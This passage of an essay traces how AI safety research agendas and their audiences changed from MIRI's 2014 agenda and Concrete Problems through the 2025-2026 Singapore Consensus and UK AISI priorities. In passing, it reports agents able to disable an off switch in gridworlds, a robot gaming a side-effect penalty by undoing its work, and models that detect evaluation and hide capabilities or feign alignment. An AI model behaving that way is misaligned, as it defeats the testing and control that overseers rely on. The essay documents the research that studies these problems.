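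The best-known result from the agenda is logical induction, an answer to the problem of logical uncertainty. MIRI's *Research* page explains it as a stock market. Each sentence φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets the prices, and

*Pₙ(φ) = 0.50*

means that on day *n* anyone may buy or sell that share for 50 cents. Roughly, the reasoner meets the criterion if no trader can earn unlimited profits from it over time. The traders in question are strategies that a computer can run in polynomial time and that risk only a finite amount.

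Suppose the reasoner sets a price of 50 cents on shares in a long series of claims, each that a particular distant digit of π is a 7. A share pays $1 if its claim is true. If the digits behave as though they were random, about one claim in ten is true, so a trader who sells one share in each of 1,000 claims takes in $500 and eventually pays out about $100. The trader's profit would keep growing as long as the price stayed at 50 cents, so a reasoner that meets the criterion must move its prices towards 10 cents, which it can do even if it has no time to calculate the digits.

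MIRI's researchers found an algorithm that does this for every sentence of a formal language. This was progress, since no program could approximate the earlier proposal by Hutter and colleagues. But the criterion forbids only unlimited profits, so the prices could be badly wrong for a very long time before they improved. That would be a serious problem for a machine that has to act on them now.

Open Philanthropy examined this work in 2016, before MIRI had written up logical induction. MIRI chose five recent results it considered noteworthy, four of them on logical uncertainty. Two advisers reviewed each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda would make AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a day.

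Open Philanthropy reported that the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Its staff compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but recommended a single grant of $500,000. The advisers agreed strongly that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

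All four advisers (Amodei, Christiano, Olah and Steinhardt) had just published Concrete Problems, and Dewey had co-written the FLI priorities, so five of the people who helped judge MIRI's agenda had co-written one of the other two. They may have preferred their own approach, but the outside academics were not much more impressed, and Christiano, who had worked on MIRI's problems himself, was the most optimistic of the four advisers. Open Philanthropy called its view of the agenda's relevance particularly tentative.

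The review also shows how narrow MIRI's readership was. Although Dewey knew the subject well and had 100 hours, his organisation wasn't confident that it fully understood the research. Its staff had particular trouble finding an outside reviewer for a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on proofs about a system's own reasoning. The reviewer they found was impressed, and thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. That may be true, but it would make a low score very weak evidence against the research.

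Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid to be associated with it. If so, a document written for a few specialists had affected many people outside its intended audience.

MIRI traced part of the disagreement to its pessimism about aligning advanced AI without new paradigms "more theoretically principled than present-day machine learning". In 2017 an outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in safety sent Open Philanthropy a very positive review of logical induction. Largely because of this review, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget, although most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical. A strategy that depends on a few exceptional readers can work this way, but this reader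 came from machine learning, the field the agenda had mostly bypassed.

### MIRI changes its readers

MIRI soon moved away from the agenda. It wrote in a strategy update that its main effort from 2017 to 2020 went into new research that needed much more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. MIRI (2024) reports that it began gradually reducing its alignment research then, and began moving into governance and public awareness in 2023.

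According to the same strategy update, MIRI had previously directed its outreach at "the sort of people who might do relevant technical work". Now it would concentrate on policymakers and on groups that might influence them, including AI researchers and the general public. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

MIRI said it made the change because alignment research everywhere, including its own, had gone too slowly, not because of a shortage of specialist readers. Some of its staff also found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more capable than they had expected, and policymakers and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. The many extra researchers whom Karnofsky had wanted in 2013 had begun to arrive, but this did little to reassure MIRI, which thought most of the field worked on topics that missed the main difficulties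 or assumed them away.

One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed with the new emphasis. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer term, and preferred technical arguments, ideally with empirical evidence, aimed at another audience of government advisers, regulators and decision-makers at laboratories.

The change ended the programme the 2014 agenda had described. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (abramdemski, 2024) reported that MIRI had eliminated its Agent Foundations team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. On its research page, MIRI calls alignment research "a fairly small part" of its work. It now publishes a governance agenda with questions about how to avoid extinction, a word the 2014 agenda did not use.

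MIRI hasn't entirely stopped addressing researchers. In June 2026, its *Announcing* (2026) listed six new papers by its governance team for a workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference whose authors Grace and her colleagues had surveyed ten years earlier.

### What the FLI grants produced

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) could most easily find out whether academics would work on safety, because it had paid some of them to do so. Its *2016 Annual Report* (2017) credits the 37 teams it funded with "scores of scientific papers". Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports FLI's figures of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees organised or attended. That is a little over one paper per project in the year and a half the projects had been running.

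Paper counts can't show how much of this work was new. FLI had told applicants not to relabel existing research as safety work, but by 2017 Open Philanthropy had become more worried that some researchers would do just that. It also tried to judge what would have happened without the grants:

- Dewey considered four projects particularly likely to help the field grow.
- Nine others looked promising and seemed unlikely to have happened without this funding.
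- Six projects concerned policy and strategy, and at least some of these would probably have gone ahead anyway.
- Eight grants went to effective altruists who would probably have pursued similar projects without them.

About a third of the projects (13 of 37) therefore looked like clear successes or promising new work. Dewey had low confidence in these judgements because he hadn't studied the projects in depth. He was also not a neutral judge, since he had helped FLI run the grant programme before he joined Open Philanthropy.

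The letter and the grants also had effects outside the funded projects. Hector Munoz-Avila, a programme director at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), contacted Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell then argued for wording similar to FLI's in an NSF call for proposals. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like Russell might have more influence over government funders than it had thought. This supports FLI's decision to work through established professors, because a public agency can keep funding safety research long after a small charity has spent its money.

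Concrete Problems was written for people who trained models and FLI's grants were for academics, but some of the same people worked on both. FLI's money also supported a workshop that Steinhardt, a coauthor of the paper, ran at ICML in 2016. Amodei, another coauthor, sat on FLI's review panel and recommended 11 proposals for the second round. Most of them probably would not have advanced without him, and four eventually received grants.

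### Experiments after Concrete Problems

Christiano and Amodei soon ran a version of an experiment from their own paper. In 2017 they and their colleagues, some of them at DeepMind, trained agents without showing them any score. A person compared pairs of short video clips and chose the one in which the agent did better. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and the agent then trained on those predictions. The agents learned to play Atari games and move simulated robots, although people judged less than 1 percent of what they did. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, without anyone writing an objective that defined a backflip.

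Later work used human feedback to make language models follow instructions, an approach close to the plan for scalable oversight in *Concrete Problems*. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of the research literature, lists this work among the influential examples of safety research. It also solved a practical problem for companies, which had a commercial reason to want such models, whether or not they had read *Concrete Problems*.

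DeepMind researchers built the shared tests proposed in the paper. Their AI Safety Gridworlds, also from 2017, are eight small simulated worlds, each for a different safety problem. The agent sees a reward, while the researchers keep a separate score for whether it behaved as they wanted. In one world the agent can disable an off switch, and in another it can push a box into a corner where nobody can retrieve it. The researchers tried two standard learning agents, and neither solved the problems satisfactorily.

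Researchers studying side effects found a new fault in penalizing a robot for changes relative to inaction, because the robot can score higher by undoing its own work. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for taking a vase off a conveyor belt that would otherwise carry it over an edge. The robot loses 4 points for each unit of change from what would have happened without it, and saving the vase counts as one unit. If the robot saves the vase and stops there, it scores 10 − 4 = 6. If it then loses 1 point by putting the vase back on the belt, the vase breaks and there is no change to penalize, so the robot scores 10 − 1 = 9.

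Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind addressed this in 2018 by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on, and penalising the robot only for making states harder to reach. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the method penalises the robot for putting it back. A designer still has to decide which states matter, but the method is more precise than anything on the subject in Concrete Problems.

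These examples match the proposals well, but they make up only a small part of the research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases in November 2023, followed references from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 of nearly 2,800 candidates. They sorted the papers by the risk each one addresses. The most common risk was noise and outliers (corrupted or unusual inputs), followed by a lack of monitoring, which includes research on understanding neural networks. Unsafe exploration and changing data distributions, which correspond to two of the five problems, were less common. Papers on agents that resist correction or seize their own reward fell mainly into the smallest group, along with papers on extinction and superintelligence. Only about a tenth of the papers offered theoretical algorithms with proofs.

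By late 2023, published safety research looked much more like ordinary machine learning than like MIRI's agenda. The search method exaggerates this somewhat, because a search for "robust" finds many papers about noisy data and the databases omit LessWrong, where much of the theoretical discussion took place. They also omit most preprints, which AI companies often use to publish their research.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue from their results that presenting AI safety as mainly a matter of extinction may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and may turn people who doubt predictions of extinction against safety measures in general. Amodei and his co-authors had made nearly the same judgement in 2016. Critch and Krueger later argued for naming extinction openly, so the question was still unsettled in 2025.

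### Agendas of 2025 and 2026

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). They came from AI companies, universities, governments and charities, and hoped to encourage cooperation among scientists, developers and policymakers. Russell and Tegmark sat on the steering committee, and the new agenda clearly draws on their 2015 paper. It defines verification and validation by the same two questions as that paper, and it has a separate part on control.

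In 2015 Russell and his co-authors covered labour economics, liability and self-driving cars, whereas Bengio and colleagues exclude policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Bengio and colleagues still write for policymakers, and they group the technical work under headings such as child safety, cyber misuse and loss of control so that a minister can find what to fund. A companion report on AI agents, with advice from leading developers, sets out ten principles for companies that build or use agents. One principle is interruptibility, so industry guidance now includes the off switch.

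Bengio and colleagues also appeal to their readers' interests more directly than FLI did. They argue that doubts about safety are slowing the adoption of AI, and that rival companies and countries can share some safety research without losing much, as Boeing and Airbus do with information about aviation safety. The vocabulary has also become less of an obstacle. Their glossary defines artificial superintelligence in one line among other technical terms and cites Bostrom as one of the sources for such definitions.

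Some dangers that earlier authors could only imagine now interfere with real tests. According to Bengio and colleagues, behaviour that undermines human control has become "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". Some models can detect when they are being evaluated and may then hide what they can do. Concrete Problems raised a similar worry about trip wires in 2016, when nobody could test it. Researchers can now study deception in real models as well as through MIRI's theory or in toy worlds.

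The British government's AI Security Institute funds alignment research from many disciplines. Its agenda, *Our priority research areas*, covers how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. The institute divides these two challenges into questions for each discipline, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and advises readers to go straight to their own field. Like FLI in 2015, it doesn't rank the fields, and it warns that a longer entry doesn't mean greater importance.

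This structure shows how UK AISI restates the problems for different audiences. For learning theorists, it describes how a model can do well in training and then act unsafely because its inputs have changed, its reward was wrong or human oversight failed. These are close to three of the five problems from 2016, but UK AISI asks readers to explain them mathematically. Theorists and experimenters can now apply to the same fund, whereas in 2014 and 2016 they would have read different documents by different groups.

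The laboratories differ in how much they tell outsiders. An unofficial summary of Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes it as a "tasting menu" of open problems. One is to find out whether models have hidden goals or only pretend to be aligned. This is a version of MIRI's worry about deception that people with access to models can test. OpenAI had no public alignment agenda when Arb Research compiled *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, although one OpenAI researcher had published personal views. A company can direct its own safety researchers without publishing an agenda, so publishing one is most useful to a laboratory that also wants outside help.

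The audiences of 2014–2016 have partly merged. Theorists, academics and laboratory staff now contribute to the same agendas, though each group may still read a different part. Policymakers have become a separate audience. They receive an agenda that presents safety as a condition for using AI with confidence, as well as MIRI's request to stop building more general systems.

### Why citation counts cannot settle the cause

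The agendas written for machine-learning researchers appear to have drawn the larger response, but they also had far more potential readers. Suppose Concrete Problems had persuaded 2 percent of the 1,634 authors whom Grace and her colleagues contacted, and MIRI had persuaded 20 percent of 50 suitable logicians. Concrete Problems would have gained 33 researchers and MIRI 10, although MIRI would have been ten times as persuasive. These rates are invented, but a citation count would not show any such difference in persuasiveness.

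Machine learning was also growing very quickly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that safety publications had increased since 2016, the year Concrete Problems came out, and they assume that the spread of deep learning explains part of the rise. If machine learning grew tenfold and the share of its researchers who studied safety stayed the same, safety papers would grow tenfold without anyone changing their mind. Their collection can't distinguish this kind of growth from a change in researchers' views. Concrete Problems and the FLI priorities were also among the 11 papers whose references they followed, which favours work connected to those two. The bias is small because only 117 of the candidates came from that search.

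Employers are another explanation. OpenAI and DeepMind paid for much of the research described above, and a researcher on a company's safety team would probably have studied safety whichever list was popular. MIRI could offer only a handful of positions, and few other employers wanted people who could work on the Löbian obstacle. The documents' authors also influenced some of the funding by advising Open Philanthropy.

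A citation does not show that a paper changed what someone did. Researchers often cite a well-known list in their introduction to explain why a project they had already planned is important. Safe exploration was well studied before 2016, so Concrete Problems may have had little influence on later work on the topic.

Side effects are a better test because there was much less earlier research to continue, and the 2018 methods start from ideas set out in Concrete Problems. But the paper did not bring Krakovna in from outside, since she had helped found FLI and had given the authors detailed feedback before they published it.
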